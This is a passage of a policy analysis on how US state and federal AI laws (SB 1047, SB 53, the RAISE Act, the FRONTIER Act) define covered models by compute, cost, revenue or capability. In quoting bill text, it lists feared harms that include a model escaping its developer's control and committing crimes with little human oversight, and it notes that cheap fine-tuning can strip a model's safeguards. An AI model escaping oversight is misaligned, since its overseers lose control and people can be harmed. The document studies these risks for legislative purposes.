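The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it and concluded, correctly or not, that the score did not outweigh their other criteria. The rest may have ignored the law. In each case, an outsider sees only a website with no audit, and the employer does not have to explain why, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

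Employers' discretion may also have skewed the published audits. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. Four-fifths is a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. An employer with worse results had a reason to decide that its tool was outside the law, or to stop using it. The study could not distinguish these effects from the possibility that most audited tools were fair.

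Weak enforcement explains part of the silence. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Better enforcement would have caught more, but inspectors would still have had to find out how much weight each employer gave a score.

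The EU's registration rule partly addresses this problem. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exception must register the system, so regulators can see the claim and ask for the reasoning. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have abolished this requirement, but the final regulation kept it and only shortened the form. Its recitals call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

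Colorado's 2026 law has nothing similar. A business that decides its software does not materially influence a decision does not have to post or file anything, and a rejected applicant may never learn about the software. Colorado's test is easier to meet than New York's, though, because a score only has to affect the outcome, not outweigh everything else. The attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and objective indicators. A rule could presume, for example, that a ranking affected the outcome whenever an employer interviewed people in ranked order. The employer would then have to show that it did not.

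## Defining AI by training compute and cost: California's SB 1047

A use-based law works poorly for a general chatbot because the developer cannot predict how customers will use it. California's Senate Bill 1047 therefore determined which AI models it covered by how much computing went into training them and, later, how much that computing cost. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

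The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the developer of a "covered model" to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, crimes on that scale by an AI acting with little human oversight, or something comparably grave. It defined a covered model by training compute and cost, without reference to these harms.

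### Why the drafters counted operations

A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 120 days. A cloud company can make the same calculation for the chips it rents out, and Wiener's bill relied on this. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required operators of large computing clusters to find out who the customer was and whether it meant to train one.

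The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, quotes Wiener's explanation that a model's average performance rises predictably with its training compute, while its performance on any single task is less predictable. Safety tests of the largest models of the time, which had used about 10^25 operations, had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so Wiener thought it prudent to start testing above 10^26.

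The main weakness of compute as a measure is that it predicts a model's performance on single tasks less well than its overall ability. The abilities that worried Wiener, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, are single tasks.

The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more compute than that to report to the federal government. Using the same figure meant that companies had to do the calculation only once, and that the bill covered no publicly known model when Wiener introduced it. The policy analyst Dean Ball called parts of the bill "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024).

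### The comparative clause and the words "in 2024"

The February text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the common benchmarks developers use to compare models. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz liked this extension, but readers disagreed about what it meant. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) summarised the clause as covering models that perform like a state-of-the-art one, a standard that would rise every year. The bill instead fixed the standard at the performance of a very large model from 2024.

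In the first half of the definition, "in 2024" was a leftover from earlier drafting. Read literally, it would have excluded a model trained in 2025 from the operation count. The Senate committee's analysis noted the mistake in a footnote, and the California Legislature's text of 8 April deleted the words from that half. The drafters kept them in the comparative half because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If a company in 2027 used only 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the clause would still have covered its model.

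A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what this would mean in practice, and predicted the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The committee's staff partly agreed and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common. Wiener promised to clarify the definition. Even a favourable review, *Thoughts on SB 1047*, suggested simplifying the criteria for covered models.

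The clause would also have covered more companies over time, because within a few years a start-up might have been able to train a model that was exceptional by 2024 standards.

### The $100 million test

On 5 June Wiener deleted the comparative clause and added a cost threshold. The California Legislature's text of that date covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

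The advocacy groups sponsoring the bill had said for months that the models it covered would cost over $100 million to train. Their explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* gave this figure, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation among the sponsors, repeated it to the Senate committee. But the figure reflected 2024 prices, and the same number of operations would probably cost much less by 2028, so the sponsors' statement would not have protected a start-up then. The amendment wrote the $100 million threshold into the bill. The law blog Inside Global Tech explained the cost test as a way to exclude small companies' models.

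The rented chips in the earlier example would run for 57.6 million chip-hours. Training would cost about $115 million at $2 an hour, so the model would be covered, but at $1.50 an hour the same model would cost about $86 million and would not be. A second edit, in June, based the calculation on prices at the start of training, so price changes during training could not alter a company's status.

A model had to meet both tests, so as computing became cheaper, the dollar figure would increasingly have determined which models were covered. Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the operation count could exclude models from the definition but could not add any. The law would have covered whichever models were most expensive to train, and models of a given ability would no longer have been covered once the price of training them fell far enough. Staff of the California Assembly Committee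 on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted this in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), writing that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure itself.

The committee let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the operation count from 2027. The committee's staff thought the number might prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, while in five years a model trained with 10^26 might be harmless and hardly worth testing compared with models a thousand times larger. The division could not change the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

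### Closing the capability exit

Until June, the bill would also have let a developer avoid most of its duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill invited the developer to make this judgement before training the model. Ball thought it very hard to guarantee that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool. The Chamber of Commerce called the provision a "catch-22" because a company must train a model before it can test it.

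The Senate committee's staff had answered that the bill did not forbid training without the certificate, and that most developers would be unable to give one and would have to take precautions instead. That was a fair reading of the text, but it meant that the exemption would rarely have applied. The Assembly committee removed it. Its staff reasoned that if models above the threshold were risky enough to regulate, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. From then on, a model's capabilities affected the precautions its developer had to take but not whether the bill covered it.

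The same committee found and closed two gaps in the bill's exemptions that the largest companies could have used. The definition of "developer" excluded "a computing cluster", so the staff asked whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model there and no longer count as a developer. The bill also exempted "derivative" copies from most duties without specifying that somebody else had to own them, so a company could have avoided those duties by copying its own model unchanged to other machines and releasing the copy.

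### Who answers for a modified copy?

Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Far more people can afford to fine-tune a covered model than to train one from scratch. The bill therefore had to define when the original developer stopped being responsible for a modified copy.

| Text | A model trained from scratch is covered if it took | A fine-tuned copy becomes the fine-tuner's own covered model |
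|---|---|---|
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | Never |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | After more than 25% of the original training compute |
| 20 June | The same, with the operation count adjustable from 2027 | From 3 × 10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027 |
| Final, August | The same | From 3 × 10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027, and more than $10 million |

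Under the April text, a model counted as a derivative unless it was "entirely independently trained." If someone had spent $50 million turning a published model into something quite different, the company that published the original would still have had to guard against harm from the new model. Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that a developer would answer for harm caused by any user of any app built on its model. Open-model developers also worried about the shutdown duty, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee limited that duty to copies under the developer's control.

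The 25% rule made people who heavily retrained a model responsible for their version, but it depended on the original model's training compute, which developers seldom publish. The June text therefore required the original developer to give others enough information to determine whether they had reached the threshold. Two weeks later the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which fine-tuners could measure without the developer's help.

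The committee's own staff doubted that the bill set the right threshold for shifting responsibility for a fine-tuned model away from its original developer. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's guidance to customers suggested that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer than in GPT-4's reported training. Under the bill, the original developer was responsible for every copy until someone had fine-tuned it using nearly a third as much computing as its original training. "It is not clear that this is possible", the staff wrote. They left the problem for the Frontier Model Division to solve with better evidence.

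Wiener's August amendments added the $10 million test, abolished the division and gave its power over the thresholds to an existing agency. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and that no agency could change the figure. At $2 a chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations on the chips in the example would cost about $33 million, so at that price the new test excluded nobody who reached the operation count. It protected small developers in case an agency later lowered that count, so it addressed a fear about the agency's power more than a flaw in the count itself. Techdirt's *SB 1047*, written after the bill had passed, still objected that it burdened people who build on other companies' models, though under the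 final text that was true only of the very few who would spend more than $10 million.

The August rewrite seems to have introduced a mistake. The final bill lists a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $500 was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. The drafters presumably meant to include such copies, and a court might have read the bill that way. The mistake would have had limited effect, because the developer's testing had to assess what people could do by modifying the covered model.

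### Is compute a measure of risk?

The Chamber of Commerce coalition argued in April that the definition equated size with risk and was therefore both too broad and too narrow. A small model built for harm could be more dangerous than a large, benign one, but the bill would have imposed costs on the large model and ignored the small one.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in a July 2024 paper that compute thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Developers can improve a model by choosing better data, training it further at little cost, or running it longer on each answer, and none of these adds much to the number of operations used in its initial training.

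Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, defended a narrower claim that year. They proposed first using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then using tests to determine what precautions each one needs. Wiener had described the bill in nearly those terms, as setting a line above which developers should begin testing.

The filter argument is a good response to the objection that the definition covered too many models. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, its developer has spent a small part of a budget of more than $100 million on finding that out. The argument is much weaker against the objection that the definition covered too few, because a filter is useful only if it catches the dangerous models. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect that it would, since the newest abilities nearly always appeared first in the largest models.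 That expectation becomes less reasonable as smaller models catch up, and Wiener had deleted the comparative clause that would have covered them.

Start-ups and their allies objected on competition grounds. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committees that the rules for covered and derivative models would entrench the biggest companies by discouraging new entrants. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. The bill's text supported his claim after June, since a company that could spend $100 million on one training run was not small in any ordinary sense.

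Opponents' responses to the amendments suggest that the bill's scope was not the main objection for many of them. The April analysis lists nine organisations against the bill. The June analysis lists 19, although Wiener had by then removed the clause opponents had called vague and added the cost test. The new opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members were unlikely to spend $100 million training a model. The Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the changes for open-source developers and shifted its objections to penalties and liability.

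### The votes and the veto

The bill passed both chambers by wide margins, 32 to 1 in the Senate on 21 May and 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August, according to *California Senate Bill 1047*, a page on the legislation tracker BillSponsor. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine even as the definition became narrower and the penalties lighter, which again suggests that most of those who voted no were not objecting to the bill's scope.

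In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the key question as whether to base regulation on the cost and computations needed to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

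The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, but it did not try.

### How far the definition explains the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom gave the definition as the main reason for his veto, so SB 1047 passes one of the checks that Canada's AIDA failed. The Chamber of Commerce had already made the argument about small models in April, and in June it objected that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Newsom may have agreed with the Chamber because its argument was right.

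Both complaints describe the definition accurately, but they do not support the remedy that the veto message implies, which is to regulate by deployment, as the EU and Colorado do. The harms in SB 1047 do not depend much on where a company deploys its model. A terrorist could ask about pathogens using a chatbot that a supermarket deployed to suggest recipes, and a thief who steals a model's weights can use them anywhere. A list of high-risk settings would have addressed other problems, such as unfair hiring. The way to cover small models is to add an alternative test to the definition. The bill had one until June, when Wiener removed it after business groups complained that its meaning was unclear.

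Newsom also faced other strong pressures. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the August changes, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that both sides were lobbying hard. At a technology conference in San Francisco twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke of the bill's possible "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. This worry about the industry appears in the veto message only as a reference to curtailing innovation. On the day of the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor for saving California's place as a global hub (CalChamber, 2024).

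A preference for federal action explains less of Governor Newsom's veto. Several opponents wanted Congress to handle the matter, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that he disagreed with the view that California has no role. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act.

Some of Newsom's actions fit his stated reason for the veto. In the month before it, he signed over a dozen bills on specific risks of AI. Afterwards he convened a group to produce what the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quotes as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which was close to what his veto message had asked for. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had published an article against SB 1047 in August. In the group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues did not reject compute as a measure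 but advised lawmakers to combine it with others.

Newsom's later decision doesn't fit well with his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed much lighter duties. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it counted operations, he probably would not have accepted the same threshold a year later. SB 1047's heavier duties and the industry's resistance to them seem the likelier cause of the veto, with the definition serving as the most defensible public argument for it. This is an inference from what changed between the two bills, and Newsom may also have changed his mind about compute after hearing from the experts.

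Several parts of the definition suffered no recorded defeat in 2024. In April, the Senate committee based the bill's general definition of AI on wording from the OECD and a federal standards agency, and that definition reached the governor almost unchanged. No committee changed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The separate threshold for fine-tuned models changed three times, but each version kept the principle that anyone who retrains a model heavily enough becomes responsible for it. The governor criticized none of these parts in the veto message. The message also didn't mention that an agency would have revised the operation count every year from 2027, although the governor asked for a framework that can "keep pace with the technology itself".

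## Adding the size of the company: frontier AI laws and bills after SB 1047

SB 53, the successor bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, kept SB 1047's operation count but dropped its test of training cost. SB 53's heavier duties depend instead on the annual revenue of the company that trained the model. New York and the sponsors of two federal proposals then combined the operation count with a measure of company size.

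By then, models had begun to exceed the operation threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025.

### From the cost of a model to the revenue of its developer

The 8 July 2025 text of California's SB 53 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025). It set no financial threshold. A foundation model had to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

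SB 1047 did not require a model to be general-purpose, so it would have covered any kind of AI model above its thresholds. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, excludes specialised models of every size. For example, it does not cover a model trained only on genetic sequences, though such a model might help somebody design a pathogen. Newsom had objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be dangerous.

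The committee added a requirement that a large developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At the prices used in the previous section, training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $115 million, so the companies this helped would have been spending more on one model than they earned in a year. The amendment would therefore mainly have exempted start-ups that had raised a lot of money from investors but did not yet have much revenue.

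The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and covered smaller companies again, with lighter duties. A "frontier developer", which meets only the compute test, has to publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach". Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

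Because the money test now applies to the company instead of the model, cheaper computing no longer takes a model out of the law, as it could under SB 1047. Under SB 53, a company with $10 billion in revenue must meet all of the law's requirements even if training a model with 10^26 operations costs it only $5 million.

The experts Newsom convened after the veto advised lawmakers to combine compute with other measures, but they found thresholds based on general features of the developer, such as its size, mostly undesirable. SB 53 nevertheless combined compute with company size. The drafters knew that a small company could be dangerous, and the July text required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-funded developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not bring those developers under the law without new legislation.

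SB 53 also avoids most of the trouble SB 1047 had with modified copies. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10^26 operations. If a company downloads a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^25 of its own, it is not a frontier developer, and the law does not hold the original developer responsible for the new version. Nobody has to report on that version, but this gap is smaller than it would be in a law that imposed liability for releasing a dangerous model.

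### What became of "dangerous capability"

The July text also defined a "dangerous capability", and the final law does not. The term never determined which models the bill covered. It described the harms a developer had to plan for, as a list of things a model might be able to do:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or assist in one;
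- commit crimes such as extortion, theft or a violent felony with little human involvement;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The drafters moved this list into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and narrowed it. The final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker no longer counts. The drafters also widened the definition by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

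The federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 borrowed most of this wording and kept the same operation count, but it added help with a "cyber weapon" to the 2025 list of harms, which had gone out of date within a year. Three months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a marked change in the American policy debate to that announcement.

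### New York gives up its own definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on its own text. The RAISE Act's definition was closer to SB 1047's. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

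The act also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This addressed a weakness of relying on a count of computing operations, since distillation lets a developer reproduce much of a large model's ability with a small fraction of the computing.

Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model called Heron, then $8 million training a smaller model, Wren, on Heron's answers. Training Wren takes only 10^25 operations, but under the 2025 text it was still a frontier model. Now suppose a rival buys access to Heron and spends $8 million training its own copy on Heron's answers. The copy is also a frontier model, but the rival has not spent $100 million on training, so it is not a large developer and has no duties under the text. The clause kept large developers' distilled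 models under the rules, but not those of smaller companies.

The distillation provision would also have been hard to enforce. The act's definition of distillation covered only smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which is a matter of judgement, and outsiders can seldom see what a developer used to train a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in March 2026. The amendments replaced the cost tests with California's terms, including the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. Under those terms, the act covers Wren only if the company's own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Hochul presented the shared wording as a common standard for the leading technology states. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut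 the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

Illinois followed with SB 315. The governor had not yet signed it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the first federal draft, but it has since become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. None of the three states sets a minimum revenue for being a frontier developer.

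### The rich laboratory without revenue

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required large developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, to hire a licensed outside body to check their safety plans, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Unlike the state laws, the draft excluded companies with less than $50 million in revenue the year before from its definition of a frontier developer, regardless of what they had trained.

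The floor made no difference for most companies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a favourable review, observed that practically every developer was then either large or not covered. But the floor left out companies like Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses this gap as the "Ilya loophole".

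The draft would have widened the gap with a three-year suspension of state laws aimed at the development of AI models. A laboratory that relied on investment would have escaped the federal rules and been freed from its light duties in California, so no frontier AI law would have applied to it during that time.

Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. One of them, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, argued that the same rules would not suit every developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and the lowest has no money test:

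1. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.
2. A large frontier developer has also, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
3. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over the same period.

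The first tier partly closes the loophole. A laboratory without revenue would have to publish a report when it released a model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. The commerce secretary could also order it to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The laboratory would never reach the second tier, however much it spent, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. If the bill had said "either", $1 billion of spending would have been enough.

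The difference matters most for a laboratory that does not release its models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, only large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally, publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. A company that planned to build a very powerful system before selling anything would have none of these duties. It would also have no reports to publish, because it had released nothing.

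The bill also appears to have been drafted quickly. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The correct reference is the twelfth definition, and *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet.

### The tests side by side

The count of operations is the only part of the definition that no drafter changed.

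| Text | Operations | Money test for any duties | Money test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final (2024, vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Same |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Same |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None | None |
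| SB 53, committee amendment, July 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million a year | Same |
| SB 53, as enacted | Over 10^26 | None | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 | None | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | None | Over 36 months, revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

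Tests that look similar can classify the same companies differently. The first three of the four invented companies below have each trained a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with no revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI | Light duties | Not covered | Light duties |
| An AI company with revenue of $150 million a year that has spent $2 billion on AI | Light duties | Light duties | Middle tier |
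| A supermarket chain with revenue of $40 billion a year that has spent $400 million on AI | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| An AI company with revenue of $2 billion a year whose best model took 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The supermarket chain has the full duties in California because of its revenue from groceries. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models might be. Spending on AI is a better measure, since it pays for the computing, data and staff that make models more capable. But it is easier to dispute, because a company has to decide how much of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary is "attributable to" AI development.

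As the last company shows, these laws adopted little of the original case for entity-based definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for using a company's spending on AI research as the trigger, partly because many risks come from what a developer does before and around a model's release, such as using it internally or failing to protect its weights. On that view, the size of a particular model should matter less. Every text in the table that measures a company's size also requires a model above 10^26 operations, so the company test can only exempt developers or lighten their duties, and a developer that gets strong results from less computing remains outside the law.

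One such developer is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 system rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. By outside estimates, DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 with roughly a thirtieth of 10^26 operations.

### The bills of late 2026

Three stronger federal proposals followed in the autumn. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft came soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. A news release carried by Targeted News Service described the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a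 formal co-sponsor.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe all three as frontier AI bills and compare them by what they would require and who would do the testing. They do not list scope among the differences. This is only weak evidence that the scope is settled, since a newsletter has little reason to dwell on definitions. In 2024, by contrast, the definition of a covered model was among the first things SB 1047's critics attacked.

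The duties differ greatly. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Department block a release. It would also let a federal AI centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A finished model has no rate of growth, so this last power would have to apply to a company's research over time, which is not what SB 53 regulates. The operation count identifies a company that has started a large training run, but a developer can also make a model much more capable through many smaller experiments.

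The FRONTIER Act changed most visibly in its effect on state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it regulated, and Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. None of the three late bills would override stronger state laws. Bullock had judged the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed its effect on the states. Redefining "frontier developer" would not have met that objection, because it was about who regulates.

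### Did the definition work, or did the duties shrink?

One explanation for the convergence is that 10^26 operations is a good definition. A developer can check it before training starts, it needs no judgement about what a model is for, and it covers few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies. Legislators in three states and sponsors from both parties in Congress have used it or something close to it.

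The other explanation is that legislators cut the duties until the boundary was no longer worth fighting over. SB 53 omits SB 1047's yearly outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The committee's staff noted that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for a developer's safety plan. The final text also leaves out the audits that the committee had added in July 2025, which would have begun in 2030.

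For the state laws, the second explanation fits the evidence better. The definition Newsom accepted in SB 53 covers fewer kinds of model than SB 1047's did and gives more weight to size, in this case the size of the company. If the definition had been the obstacle to SB 1047, SB 53 should have fared worse. New York's experience supports the same explanation, but less clearly, because legislators there changed the definition and the duties in the same amendments.

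The California Senate's 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 in May 2025 is weak evidence of support for the bill's duties on frontier developers, because the bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed the final text, which included those duties, by 29 to 8, close to its vote on the final version of SB 1047.

The federal bills are a problem for the second explanation, because their sponsors kept the operation count while making the duties heavier. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 included audits, emergency orders and fines of up to $10 million a day for violating those orders. Its sponsors limited the added burden by reserving the most expensive duties for companies with billions in revenue, so they evidently considered the compute threshold sound enough to keep using. But no legislature has yet enacted heavy duties based on that threshold. LegiScan's *US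 HB9925* (2026) listed the July bill as still in committee in September. A 2025 Senate bill, which has not become law either, also defined an advanced AI system by 10^26 operations alone, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported, and would have required developers to submit such systems to a federal evaluation programme.

Copying explains much of the remaining agreement among these laws and bills. Once California had enacted its text, other drafters could borrow it without reopening the argument, and companies that already complied there had reason to prefer the same words elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's three-part definition of a foundation model matches SB 53's. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, said the June draft would make the leading state rules national standards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust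 but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that jurisdictions are converging mainly on duties, especially publishing a safety framework, while the size of the models covered still varies.

The state laws probably passed because their duties were lighter, and they look alike because lawmakers borrowed from earlier texts. The operation count made both passage and borrowing easier by giving opponents no vague phrase to attack, but no one has yet seriously tried to avoid it. Brookings reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". At present, a company that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations avoids only a published report and some paperwork about incidents. If Congress required government approval before release, stopping there could save a company months of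 waiting, and developers would have a strong reason to find out how good a model they can train below the threshold.

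## Defining AI by what it can do

A capability-based definition would cover a model that can, for example, help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network, even if its developer had stopped training just below 10^26 operations. Those abilities are much closer to the harms legislators fear than a count of operations is.

The difficulty is that somebody has to measure an ability before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the answer depends on the test.

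Suppose a law covers any model that can solve 80% of an official set of 50 hacking exercises. The developer gives its model one attempt at each, and the model solves 31, fewer than the 40 that would bring it under the law. A government tester gives the same model tools for running code and five attempts at each exercise, and it solves 44. Unless the law specifies the tools and the number of attempts, the developer and the tester can both claim to have followed it. Chance also affects results near the threshold. A model that solves such exercises 80% of the time on average would score below 40 on about two tests in five.

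A drafter could write every condition of the test into the law. Developers could then tune their models to score just under the threshold, and exercises that are hard today might be trivial in two years.

### How the possible tests compare

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, soon after the veto of SB 1047, compares the elements a definition could use. It describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A definition that relies on a chain of proxies can stop serving its purpose, especially once companies start designing models around the compute threshold. Testing capability directly removes one proxy, so the definition still works when developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

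| Ground for coverage | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure and to estimate before training | Misses capable models that took little compute |
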